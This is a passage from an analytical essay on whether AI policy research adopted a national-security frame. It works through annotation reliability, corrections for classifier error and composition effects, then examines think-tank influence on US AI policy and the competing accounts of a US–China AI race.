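Papers can combine the answers in any way. An author who wants chip exports licensed so that terrorists can't design a pandemic is recommending a security remedy, but isn't necessarily treating the nation as the thing in danger. An author who wants more money for universities because China's progress threatens America's survival is using the national-security frame without recommending a security remedy. Since a securitizing move concerns survival, the readers should also mark whether the author claims the nation's survival is at stake or only that it would lose influence or income.

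If only security topics became more common, scholars were probably responding to events. If security framing became more common too, the complaint that the field securitized would have real support, especially if the rise began before the policies did. If security remedies became more common without the framing, that would fit the policy-leverage defence better, because it would mean that scholars were proposing security tools to address other concerns.

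At least two people should read each sampled paper independently, and the team should report how well they agreed. The simple percentage of agreement would overstate how reliable their judgments are. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated text-sorting tasks from 14 political science studies, one of which asked whether statements at the United Nations treated climate change as a security issue. On that task, three doctoral students gave the same answer 87% of the time. But fewer than 14% of the answers were yes, so readers who said no to almost everything would have agreed nearly as often.

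Researchers usually correct for chance agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of actual disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. On the climate task, the students disagreed in about 12.7% of comparisons. Random answers with the same proportion of yeses would have disagreed in about 22%. Alpha was therefore only 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. As a rule of thumb, Krippendorff recommends at least 0.8, or 0.67 for tentative conclusions. The students had no training or practice round, so an experienced team would probably do better, but "securitization" is evidently hard to recognise even with a definition at hand.

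In another of the tasks, better instructions, with clearer definitions and explicit rules for mixed cases, raised alpha from 0.27 to 0.64. Some texts stay ambiguous anyway, so Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range instead of forcing an answer. If 45% of papers clearly used the threat frame and another 15% could reasonably go either way, the reported range would be 45% to 60%.

### Correcting a classifier's mistakes

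Reading thousands of papers by hand is slow, so the team would probably train or prompt a language model to do most of it. Nakamura and colleagues tested 13 models and found that all but the oldest agreed with the human readers about as well as the readers agreed with each other. The team would still need to check its own classifier on papers that people had coded, measuring its sensitivity (the proportion of papers with the threat frame that it flags) and its specificity (the proportion of papers without the frame that it does not flag).

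The share of papers that the classifier flags is a mixture of correct catches and false alarms:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Rearranging this gives the true share:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the classifier flags 58% of papers, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. The true share is then (0.58 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1), or 0.38 / 0.7, which is about 54%. Out of 1,000 papers, about 543 use the national-security frame. The classifier correctly flags 489 of them and wrongly flags 91 of the other 457, for a total of 580.

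The correction here is small, and it is still true that most of the field used the threat frame. If the observed share were 52%, the same formula would give 46%, which is less than half.

Classifier errors also distort trends. If the same classifier had flagged 40% of papers in an earlier period, the true share then was about 29%. The share would really have risen by about 26 points, but the classifier would show a rise of only 18. A mediocre classifier with steady error rates therefore makes a change look smaller than it is. Error rates that change over time are a bigger problem. Suppose the true share stays at 40%, but authors of all kinds start opening their papers with a sentence about China, and specificity drops from 0.9 to 0.8. The classifier's figure would climb from 42% to 48% although nobody had changed their view. The team should therefore check the classifier separately for each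 period and each type of institution.

These checks need a fairly large number of papers. With six misses in a sample of 250, as in *Contending Frames*, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 1% to 5%. The formula also assumes that each paper has a correct answer, which is doubtful because careful readers sometimes disagree. For the most ambiguous papers, a range reflects this uncertainty better than a single corrected figure.

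### Changed minds or new arrivals

Even a perfectly measured rise in security framing could have two causes. Researchers might have changed how they write about AI, or people who already wrote about it in security terms might have joined the field. A hypothetical example shows how to separate these causes. Universities publish 60 papers in each of two periods, while think tanks go from 40 to 140.

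| | Early period | Late period |
|---|---|---|
| University papers using the threat frame | 12 of 60 (20%) | 18 of 60 (30%) |
| Think-tank papers using the threat frame | 28 of 40 (70%) | 98 of 140 (70%) |
| All papers using the threat frame | 40 of 100 (40%) | 116 of 200 (58%) |

The total rises by 18 points, although the think tanks haven't changed their framing and the universities have changed theirs by only 10 points. The contribution of the universities' change is those 10 points multiplied by their average share of the papers. They supplied 60% of the papers in the early period and 30% in the late one, an average of 45%, so their change contributed 4.5 points.

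The other 13.5 points come from the changed mix of institutions. Think tanks' weight grew by 30 percentage points, and universities' weight fell by the same amount. Averaged over the two periods, 70% of think-tank papers and 25% of university papers used the frame, a gap of 45 points, and 30% of 45 is 13.5. Averaging is a convention, and other choices give different results. Changed framing accounts for 6 points with the early weights and 3 with the late weights, so the team should report both figures alongside the averaged one. In all three cases, the changed mix of institutions accounts for more points than changed framing does.

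The smaller part could be entirely due to sampling error. If the 60 university papers in each period were a random sample of many more, a rise from 12 to 18 could easily be due to chance, since the margin of error on that 10-point rise is about 15 points either way. Classifier errors make the university figures even less certain. A classifier with a specificity of 0.8 flags 20% of papers even when none of them uses the frame, so the universities' early 20% might consist entirely of false positives.

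Whether the field in this example "securitized" depends on what a critic means. If the concern is which ideas reach Washington, the 18-point rise is the relevant figure, because a congressional aide looking for something to read would find that the threat frame had gone from a minority of papers to a majority. Only the small change at the universities supports the charge that scholars bent their work to suit security institutions. The 13.5 points are instead a reason to look at the people who founded, funded and staffed the think tanks.

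That should only partly reassure a defender, because fields often change by recruiting new people. Some of the new think-tank authors may also be former university researchers. If someone moved from Oxford to Washington and began writing about threats to the nation, the table would record a change in the mix of institutions, even though that person's framing had changed. To catch such cases, the team would have to track individual authors across jobs and compare what each wrote before and after the move.

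## What did security-oriented think tanks do?

Think tanks can't make rules, so they affect policy only through officials and legislators. Researchers choose a question, gather information that officials lack, and present it in briefings and at hearings. Some later take government jobs, often for a year or two, and some send officials wording for a bill or an order. The choice of question matters most for framing. A team that spends a year studying the Chinese army's purchases can brief Congress on Chinese weapons but not on hiring software.

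Six American organisations did much of this work on AI and security. Five are research bodies: CSET, RAND, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP). The sixth, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, mainly places people in policy jobs.

### Choosing the questions

CSET opened in January 2019 with $55 million over five years from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Open Philanthropy's grant page, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, CSET would analyse emerging technologies and their security implications, starting with AI. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence agencies' research organisation. The first staff included a former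 CIA analyst of Chinese science and a former Pentagon cyber official. One of CSET's goals was to assess technology abroad, particularly in "countries of interest to U.S. policy communities", so officials' interests helped to set its agenda from the start.

Open Philanthropy made the grant because it wanted national-security officials to have advisers they would trust and who took the risks of accidents and arms races seriously. It thought officials were often too focused on technological superiority, and that pursuing superiority single-mindedly could make both more likely. Critics of race framing might share this reasoning. Two more grants in 2021 brought Open Philanthropy's total support to about $102 million.

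CSET has continued to focus on its audience's concerns. For 2026 it planned more work on the Chinese and American technology industries and on how the government can use AI for national-security missions, according to CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). It called its first spring symposium "How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition". Its 2025 donors included Google's charitable arm, which gave at least $1 million, and Eric Schmidt, who gave between $100,000 and $1 million. The defence contractor Leidos and the chipmaker Nvidia gave smaller amounts. Open Philanthropy is not on that year's list.

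RAND has advised the American military since the 1940s and still gets most of its funding from national-security agencies. RAND's *How We're Funded* reports revenue of $469.7 million for the 2025 financial year, with about 52% from defence, homeland-security and other national-security agencies and about 19% from foundations and other contributions. Philanthropic money matters more for AI than its share suggests. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* records a $6 million grant from Open Philanthropy to that center in August 2024. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* records another $2.5 million in May 2025, part of which went to a policy training programme and a centre for China studies. RAND also started its own initiative on the geopolitics of AGI, which it funds from its own income and gifts.

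Matheny, who now heads RAND, says in ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future* that most RAND researchers pick their own projects. That choice has limits, since RAND tells applicants they will spend most of their time on policy analysis.

CNAS, a Washington think tank on defence and foreign policy, began a project on AI safety and stability in August 2022 with Open Philanthropy's support. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* lists a grant of $5.1 million over three years. In the project's announcement (CNAS, 2022), director of studies Paul Scharre called AI "powerful but brittle" and said that countries using it for national security needed to make it safe and reliable. The project now covers the safety of military AI, Chinese decision-making, and economic tools for shaping where AI spreads, according to CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Security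 and Stability*. CNAS thus treats AI accidents largely as a danger of military competition.

SCSP has the most openly competitive purpose of the six. Its stated aim is to strengthen America's long-term competitiveness. Schmidt set it up in 2021, as the National Security Commission on AI, which he had chaired, was closing. SCSP is the Commission's permanent, privately funded successor, and is run by the Commission's former executive director, Ylli Bajraktari.

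### Data, testimony and staff

In September 2025 CSET published a study of nearly 3,000 AI-related contracts awarded by the Chinese military, which showed that commercial firms as well as traditional state contractors were supplying it. Few congressional offices could have found and read thousands of Chinese procurement documents. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, gave the keynote speech at a CSET conference based partly on the study. CSET said in its annual report that the study informed congressional oversight of chip exports.

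Detailed research can also complicate the idea of a race. In April 2026 Lohn, a CSET researcher, testified to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which had proposed the "Manhattan Project-like" programme. He said in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026) that China seemed to be "competing in a different AI race". In his view, American companies were trying to build the most capable systems at any cost, while Chinese companies were spreading cheap, freely available ones. But a different CSET team had published several reports in 2025 arguing that China was aggressively pursuing AGI.

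Such researchers also testified before legislators. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023), the transcript of a September 2023 hearing on threats from new technology, lists three witnesses: Gregory Allen of CSIS, Jeff Alstott of RAND and Dewey Murdick of CSET. All three were former government officials. Allen had been director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center before he took over CSIS's AI centre. CSIS is an older institution whose donors include governments, foundations and arms manufacturers. It takes no policy positions, so Allen spoke only for himself in *Advanced Technology*. He discussed cheap armed drones, engineered pathogens and forged media. Murdick said in his own statement, CSET's *Advanced Technology*, that officials are "continuously bombarded with warnings about looming threats".

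This witness list is some evidence of a security framing, but a subcommittee on emerging threats held the hearing. Most participants in the six Senate hearings on AI oversight that Leach studied came from the technology industry.

Think tanks also lend staff to the government. Matheny worked in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022, where he hired Ben Buchanan, who led CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports, based on documents the Examiner obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed the university every month. Buchanan later helped design the limits on chip exports to China.

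Senator Ted Cruz complained in 2024 that experts hired in this way might shape policy to suit the funders of the organisations they came from. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He pointed out that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The government paid Buchanan's salary, so the complaint can only be about his earlier ties to CSET.

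Horizon recruits people with technical knowledge and places them as fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Politico found that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows, according to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023). Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said it was a conflict of interest for the fellows to work on laws in which their funder had an interest. Horizon replied that the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that it did not screen applicants for ideology, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

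The fellowships can have a lasting effect even if nobody directs the fellows. Founders Pledge, a charity that recommends Horizon to donors, reported in *Horizon Institute for Public Service* that everyone who had finished a fellowship had stayed in policy or public service. RAND's alumni follow similar paths. A RAND job advertisement on Daybook lists the National Security Council, the Defense Department, the export-control bureau, Congress, OpenAI and Anthropic among their later employers. These careers explain how security specialists came to know the officials they advised, but they don't show what the specialists argued for in those jobs.

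### RAND and Executive Order 14110

RAND's part in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI is the best-documented case of a think tank helping to draft AI policy, although most of the evidence comes from RAND or its opponents. Two of the main people involved, Jason Matheny and Alstott, had recently left the White House. *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), a summary Matheny gave to Congress, records that he led policy on technology and national security there before joining RAND in July 2022. Alstott had worked in the same offices.

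At the September 2023 hearing, Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, made six proposals:

1. Owners of very large computing clusters, such as those with more than 10,000 advanced chips, should report them to the government, secure them and check who is using them for the biggest jobs.
2. Developers of the most powerful models should protect them from theft. He suggested covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations, several times more than any model then in existence.
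3. Independent assessors should examine those models before training, during it and before release, and developers should hold back unsafe ones until they fix them.
4. Companies and the government should have a legally protected way to tell each other about safety problems.
5. Suppliers of made-to-order DNA, and of machines that make it, should check who their customers are.
6. Those suppliers should also screen orders for dangerous sequences.

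Biden signed the order six weeks later. In December, Politico reported that RAND researchers had been central to the order's requirements for AI companies, and that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* summarises the story, which described Matheny and Alstott as well-known effective altruists. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence to look for the best ways to help others, and many of its members worry about AI catastrophe.

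A letter from Cruz to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), cites more of Politico's findings. RAND's senior information scientist (Alstott's post) and other staff had reportedly given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for Section 4, on safety and security. The letter also cites Politico as reporting that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help a few days before Biden signed the order. Cruz is a hostile source who presented the order as part of a campaign to censor Americans.

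A RAND spokesperson told Politico that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some of the order's provisions. Sella Nevo, who ran a RAND centre on biological and technological risks, told VentureBeat that the story had a "conspiratorial tone" and that advising policymakers "is literally what we do". He also said that his centre had not worked on the order, and that the order's provisions on protecting model weights came from voluntary commitments the White House had announced months earlier.

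Politico and RAND could both be describing a recommendation written as a draft provision. It seems safe to conclude that RAND supplied text or detailed proposals to officials who wanted them, but it is much less certain how much of the text ended up in the order. Cruz's claim that the order "captures all six" of Alstott's proposals is too strong. The order used the 10^26 threshold and required reports on large clusters. But it required developers to report the results of their own tests, without giving anyone the power Alstott wanted to keep an unsafe model off the market.

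Alstott's testimony was also a security argument. He warned mainly that a terrorist or a lone individual could use AI to start a pandemic, and he recommended communicating "responsibly with our competitors" about safety. The testimony, RAND's best-known intervention, contains little framing of AI as a race. Critics of effective altruism in Politico had a different complaint, that attention to catastrophe was displacing work on bias and misinformation.

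### Was security the default lens?

Critics charge that these organisations supplied so many witnesses, staff and proposals that officials came to see AI as a security matter first. CSET's arguments for regulation partly support this charge. In May 2025 Helen Toner, a founding member of its staff, told a House subcommittee that the government had a "critical national security interest" in monitoring leading AI companies, in testimony that CSET published. Other CSET researchers argued that a plan to stop states from regulating AI would hold back innovation and even endanger national security. Consumer protection or states' rights would have been more obvious grounds for opposing the plan. The researchers may have believed the security argument, or chosen it because Congress would listen to it.

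Staff at the think tanks also criticized the idea of an AI race. In November 2018, two months before CSET opened, Toner, Jeffrey Ding and Remco Zwetsloot, who later founded Horizon, published an essay in *Foreign Affairs* on the dangers of treating AI as a zero-sum contest between America and China. In December 2019 CSET published a paper by Andrew Imbrie and Elsa Kania on how the great powers could work together on AI safety, and similar worries led to its counts of race language in the news. With an Open Philanthropy grant of only about $101,000, CNAS ran a working group of American, Russian, Chinese and European experts on preventing miscalculation with military AI, as the funder's *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI* describes.

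*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection commissioned with the University of Pennsylvania, includes opposing views on whether a fast race is dangerous. Miles Brundage argues that competition pushes companies and countries to cut corners on safety. Sarah Kreps argues that a faster and more open race could be safer, because a long period of uncertainty about rivals' abilities makes miscalculation more likely.

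These works are good evidence that security think tanks did not simply promote an arms race. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that the think tanks treated AI mainly as a security issue, because almost all of the works are about how AI affects war, deterrence or relations between great powers. A researcher can reject the idea of an arms race and still leave out workers, patients and people whom an algorithm has wrongly flagged for fraud.

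Another defence is that officials needed help that few others could give. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Mitt Romney said that 76-year-olds like him would not work out how to regulate AI, since they could "barely use" their smartphones. CSET was publishing on the importance of AI chips a year before chip shortages made front-page news. But the lack of expertise in Congress only explains why it turned to outside experts, not why the best-funded ones worked on security. Open Philanthropy's decision to launch CSET is part of the reason they did.

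The strongest reply is that officials already saw AI this way. Cruz's 2016 warning and the creation of the National Security Commission on AI both predated CSET. Before any witness spoke at the 2023 hearing, Romney said he was more "terrified" than hopeful about AI and mentioned controls on chips and testing before release. The subcommittee's chair, Maggie Hassan, wanted AI hardware to eventually run only "fundamentally safe systems", which went further than anything Alstott proposed. But Romney also mentioned receiving many briefings from technology experts, so his opinions that day may partly have come from earlier advice.

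The think tanks therefore made the national-security framing easier to act on, though they probably did not create it. A senator worried about China or bioweapons can't do much until someone specifies a chip, a threshold or a reporting duty, and the think tanks supplied those details.

### Influence or agreement?

A government policy can resemble a think tank's proposal without having come from it. Owen Daniels of CSET told BBC News that parts of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan looked promising and resembled CSET's earlier recommendations. The administration might have got those ideas from CSET, someone else or its own staff.

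The organisations' own accounts of their impact are not very reliable, because what they say depends on the audience. Donors want to hear about impact, which critics may treat as wrongdoing. After CSET received a large grant, Murdick told The Hoya, a student newspaper, that its work had "actually been impacting how things are going" (*CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*). RAND's spokesperson, answering Politico for a critical story, had good reason to describe RAND's part as small.

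Dated documents would be better evidence of RAND's influence. They could show that the 10^26 threshold first appeared in a RAND draft and White House staff copied it, which would mean RAND influenced that provision. They could also show that officials had already chosen the number and RAND only agreed when asked to check it. The number alone isn't enough to tell, since several people could have independently picked a round power of ten. A distinctive phrase or unusual mistake shared by both texts would be stronger evidence.

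An official who opposed a measure, read a think tank's analysis and then supported the measure is much better evidence of influence than one who invited a witness to confirm an existing view. Cases in which officials refused advice are also informative. The White House took up several of Alstott's ideas but not his proposal to hold back unsafe models, which suggests that officials chose from what RAND offered according to their own priorities.

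Horizon's fellowships might allow a fairer comparison than any single case. If more congressional offices want fellows than Horizon can supply, a researcher could compare offices that received one with similar offices that asked but did not, looking at the bills they sponsored and the questions they asked witnesses before and after the placements. The fellows probably made a difference if security arguments became more common only in the offices that had them, whereas an equal increase in both groups would mean that Horizon was mostly supplying staff to legislators who were already moving that way.

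## Who promoted the story of a US–China AI race, and is it accurate?

American technology companies did much to spread the story of an AI race with China, although officials and politicians had their own reasons to believe it. The story is partly accurate, since the two countries compete to sell AI, to equip their armed forces with it and to use it across their economies. There is much weaker evidence that the Chinese government is trying to build AGI before the United States does. Yet the most drastic proposals, such as a new Manhattan Project, are based on that claim.

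### Talking about a race and running one

Four months after China published its 2017 AI plan, the Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh finished *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), a short paper that considers the risks of the race story separately from the risks of an actual race. In an actual race, developers who fear losing have a reason to cut corners on safety and governance, and conflict becomes more likely. The story can do damage even if nobody is racing. Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, took up this point, arguing that thinking in terms of a race leads people to see ethical considerations as "impediments" and makes research groups less likely to cooperate.

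A mistaken belief in a race can also start one. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) gives the example of the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when leading American experts were convinced that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles and could use them for blackmail or a surprise attack. The Soviet lead did not exist, but the United States expanded its own missile force. In *Foreign Affairs*, CNAS (2019) applied similar reasoning to AI, arguing that the main danger for each country was that the perception of a race would make everyone rush out unsafe systems.

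Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also suggested that AI researchers look for alternatives to the race story that would encourage collaboration and responsible progress. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* shared the best-paper award at a 2018 conference on AI and ethics, so at least some of the field was receptive to criticism of race framing at the time.

### What companies wanted from the story

In April 2026, Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject with Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim in *When the Chips Are Down*, a study of technology companies as power brokers in the "AI race". Liu's Transformer article, based on the study, traces the story from 2017 to spring 2026 through advertisements, lobbying documents, congressional testimony and interviews. Liu and her co-authors argue that companies used the story for different purposes as the politics changed.

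Technology executives have used the story of a race to seek funding and to resist regulation. In 2017, according to the *New Yorker*, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.

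Defence companies used the story of an AI race with China to argue for military spending. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and the software company Palantir, which made similar arguments, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The companies profited from the policy they wanted, but this doesn't prove they caused it, since the National Security Commission on AI had recommended a much bigger increase.

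Under Biden, the story's most influential promoters thought AGI was close and wanted to restrict China's access to chips. In a 2024 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed an "entente strategy", an idea he credited to a RAND draft. Allied democracies would build AI quickly and keep key chips from their rivals. Authoritarian countries could then liberalise and share in the economic benefits, or face a militarily superior alliance. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and power to beat China. Soon afterwards, he started an investment fund that mainly buys into energy, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

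Under Trump, companies and officials used the race mainly to argue against regulation. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, David Sacks said it proved that Trump was right to revoke Biden's executive order. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had already paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". Meta funded an advocacy group that ran advertisements with a similar message.

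When the White House asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its response. It cited the US–China rivalry as a reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government and loosen copyright rules on training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds related language in the submissions from Anthropic and Google, although Google used the blander phrase "global AI competition".

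Companies have used the same story to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wanted tighter chip controls to keep China from getting powerful AI first, while Nvidia opposed them, saying America would win by selling its technology to the world. Each position suits the company's interests, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia would like them as customers, but that doesn't make the companies insincere. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that both Altman and Amodei link a democratic future to democracies building AGI before authoritarian states do, and the two executives may well believe this.

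### Did the companies persuade Washington?

Liu's examples show that companies told the story and stood to gain from it, but they can't show how worried Washington would have been if companies hadn't told it. In the six Senate hearings that Leach studied, industry witnesses first linked the free development of AI with protecting American values, and several senators then made the same link. But Senator Ted Cruz had warned about losing AI leadership to China in 2016, before most of the lobbying that Liu describes.

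Other scholars give governments a larger part. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviewed academic and policy writing and concluded that the securitization of AI was largely driving the cold-war framing. Officials and commentators saw that AI had both civilian and military uses and came to regard it as key to national security. In *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an essay collection from the Bennett School of Public Policy, the historian of war Lawrence Freedman shows that domestic pressures can lock states into a competition as much as real strategic need can.

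These explanations are fairly compatible. Many officials were already worried about China, and companies gave them specific claims about AI and proposed responses. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) compares the technology industry's lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats. The comparison seems especially apt for AGI, because officials have few ways to check what a laboratory's chief executive tells them about it.

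Transformer, which published Liu's article, discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The same funder also paid for CSET, RAND's AI work and the Horizon fellowships, all of which the article lists among the organisations that shaped or staffed Biden's policy. Any influence from this funding would probably have made the article more favourable to them.

Prejudice may also have made the story easier to believe. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of large technology companies, describes the "AI arms race" as part of a wider "technological jingoism". Its examples include campaigns for "clean networks" free of Chinese technology, which use hygiene as a metaphor for excluding China, and talk of a "values war", which implies that the rest of the world has no values of its own. In its view, the framing also helps big companies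 justify their expansion and deflect calls for restraint.

This argument is about how Americans talk about China, so it can't establish what China is doing. A report of a Chinese weapons programme could use an ugly metaphor and still be accurate. A double standard would be better evidence of prejudice, for example if journalists described an American laboratory's work for the Pentagon as business but a Chinese laboratory's work for the army as proof of a national plan. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, gave a more ordinary reason for the story's appeal when she told Liu it was an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word China to anything gets it done.

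### Is China trying to reach AGI first?

Ó hÉigeartaigh made the best-known case against the race story in a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes its central claim, that the story of the United States and China racing to dominate the world began as "a fiction" and largely remains one. Ó hÉigeartaigh reasoned that a country can't be in a race if nobody else is trying to win it. He argued that people in the West were almost alone in promoting the strong version of the story, and that the race to AGI that did exist was mostly between American companies.

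In the strong version, as he defined it, AI becomes good enough to speed up AI research, so the country in front pulls further ahead, turns its lead into economic and military power, and keeps that power indefinitely. He accepted that this might be possible one day, but objected that China did not seem to be acting on the idea.

China's published policy mostly supports him. The AI+ Initiative, the country's main plan for AI since August 2025, is about using AI throughout the economy, and Transformer finds no reference in it to AGI or superintelligence. In Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*, the Chinese academic Gong Ke said the document mentioned neither AGI nor chips. He added that the government understood the importance of both but was putting more emphasis on spreading AI's use. In the five-year plan it released in March 2026, China does promise to "explore development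 paths" for general AI. The phrase is cautious, and the Chinese term for general AI can also mean "general-purpose AI", a much less ambitious goal.

How a government uses scarce chips is better evidence of its aims than what it leaves out of a public plan, because it might keep its most important project secret. A state effort to build AGI by the American method of training ever larger models would need a great deal of computing power in one place, and Liu reports no concerted move by Beijing to centralise it. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has imposed the kind of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. Chinese companies also publish the weights of many of their best models, which would be unlikely if the aim were to protect a decisive national lead.

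Chinese laboratories are more interested in AGI than the government seems to be. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build it. But their laboratories have had far less money than American ones. Zhipu had raised around $2 billion by spring 2026, including from its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Chinese laboratories may also mean something different by the term. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, found that they generally defined AGI as "smart enough to do human work" and treated it as one long-term goal among several.

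Rendall and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They limited this conclusion to what China says and does in public. They also warned that this could change, because a Chinese government that believed the American story of a race might feel it had to join.

### The case that China is racing

Some specialists read the evidence differently. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* treats DeepSeek's sudden success as confirmation that the United States and China are in a race to build AGI, and says that China's national government, companies and research institutes share this goal. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* calls general AI a key strategic goal of intense research in both countries.

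The CSET reports suggest that Americans who look only at chips and data centres could underestimate China's work on AGI. Several prominent Chinese scientists doubt that enlarging language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads an institute for general AI in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, think AGI must be able to act in the physical world. A country following that route might spend its money on robotics. Still, CSET's evidence supports Chinese interest in AGI better than it supports a race, because a government can fund research toward a goal without trying to reach it before anyone else.

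President Xi Jinping's remarks are similarly ambiguous. In April 2025 he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, that AI was a strategic technology that would lead a new round of scientific and industrial change, and he called for self-reliance in advanced chips and basic software. He was stating a national ambition, partly in response to American controls, but he did not mention AGI.

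State funding is another sign of China's ambition. Amadori and colleagues cite the state-owned Bank of China's announcement of 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) for AI and robotics. They also cite reports that China had told leading AI researchers and executives to avoid travelling to the United States, for fear that they might give away secrets or that the Americans might detain them. The warning suggests that Beijing considers these people valuable to the nation. The bank's figure is harder to interpret because it would cover factory robots as well as language models.

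The strength of Chinese models is the hardest fact for sceptics of the race story to dismiss. In late 2026, the best models with freely available weights are Chinese and only some months behind the strongest American ones. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Chinese developers coped with chip controls by using hardware the rules still allowed, designing models that needed less computing power and improving their software. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, and Asia Society reports that the state is expected to underwrite its long-term success.

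An American official might reasonably care more about whether China can build AGI than whether it intends to. If AGI were within reach of any well-run laboratory, a Chinese company could build it without Beijing deciding to race. On the other hand, the gap between American and Chinese AI might matter more than its size in months suggests. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* explains that much American talk of a race now assumes that whoever automates AI research first will win, and that on current assessments China is not close to doing so.

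Chinese discussion of the subject had changed by November 2026. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improving AI "a very plain idea". The Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop its own goals and threaten human survival, though it did not call for slowing down. jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

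Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim still describes the Chinese government fairly well, but it is less certain for Chinese companies, some of which now talk about automating AI research much as American ones do. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presented this argument in 2025 as a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic. The Skeptic made the stronger case, especially on government policy, though the Believer would have more evidence today.

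### Which race?

People who argue about "the AI race" often mean different contests. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) counts two, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers, and calls both "barely controlled". Dividing the US–China race by what each side is trying to win makes claims about it easier to test.

| Race | What winning would mean | Are both countries competing? |
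|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Selling more AI models, chips and services | Yes, mainly through their companies |
| Military | Having more effective weapons, intelligence and planning | Yes |
| Diffusion | Putting AI to use more widely and getting more out of it | Yes, and China has made it the centre of its policy |
| AGI | Building AGI before the other country does | American companies are racing each other; some Chinese companies share the goal, but Beijing shows little sign of trying to get there first |

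The commercial race is real, but it may never have a winner. Lawfare points out that AI products have few of the network effects that help an early leader keep its customers by making a product more useful as more people adopt it. Being ahead still brings in money, but rivals can still compete because businesses can switch to a cheaper or better model.

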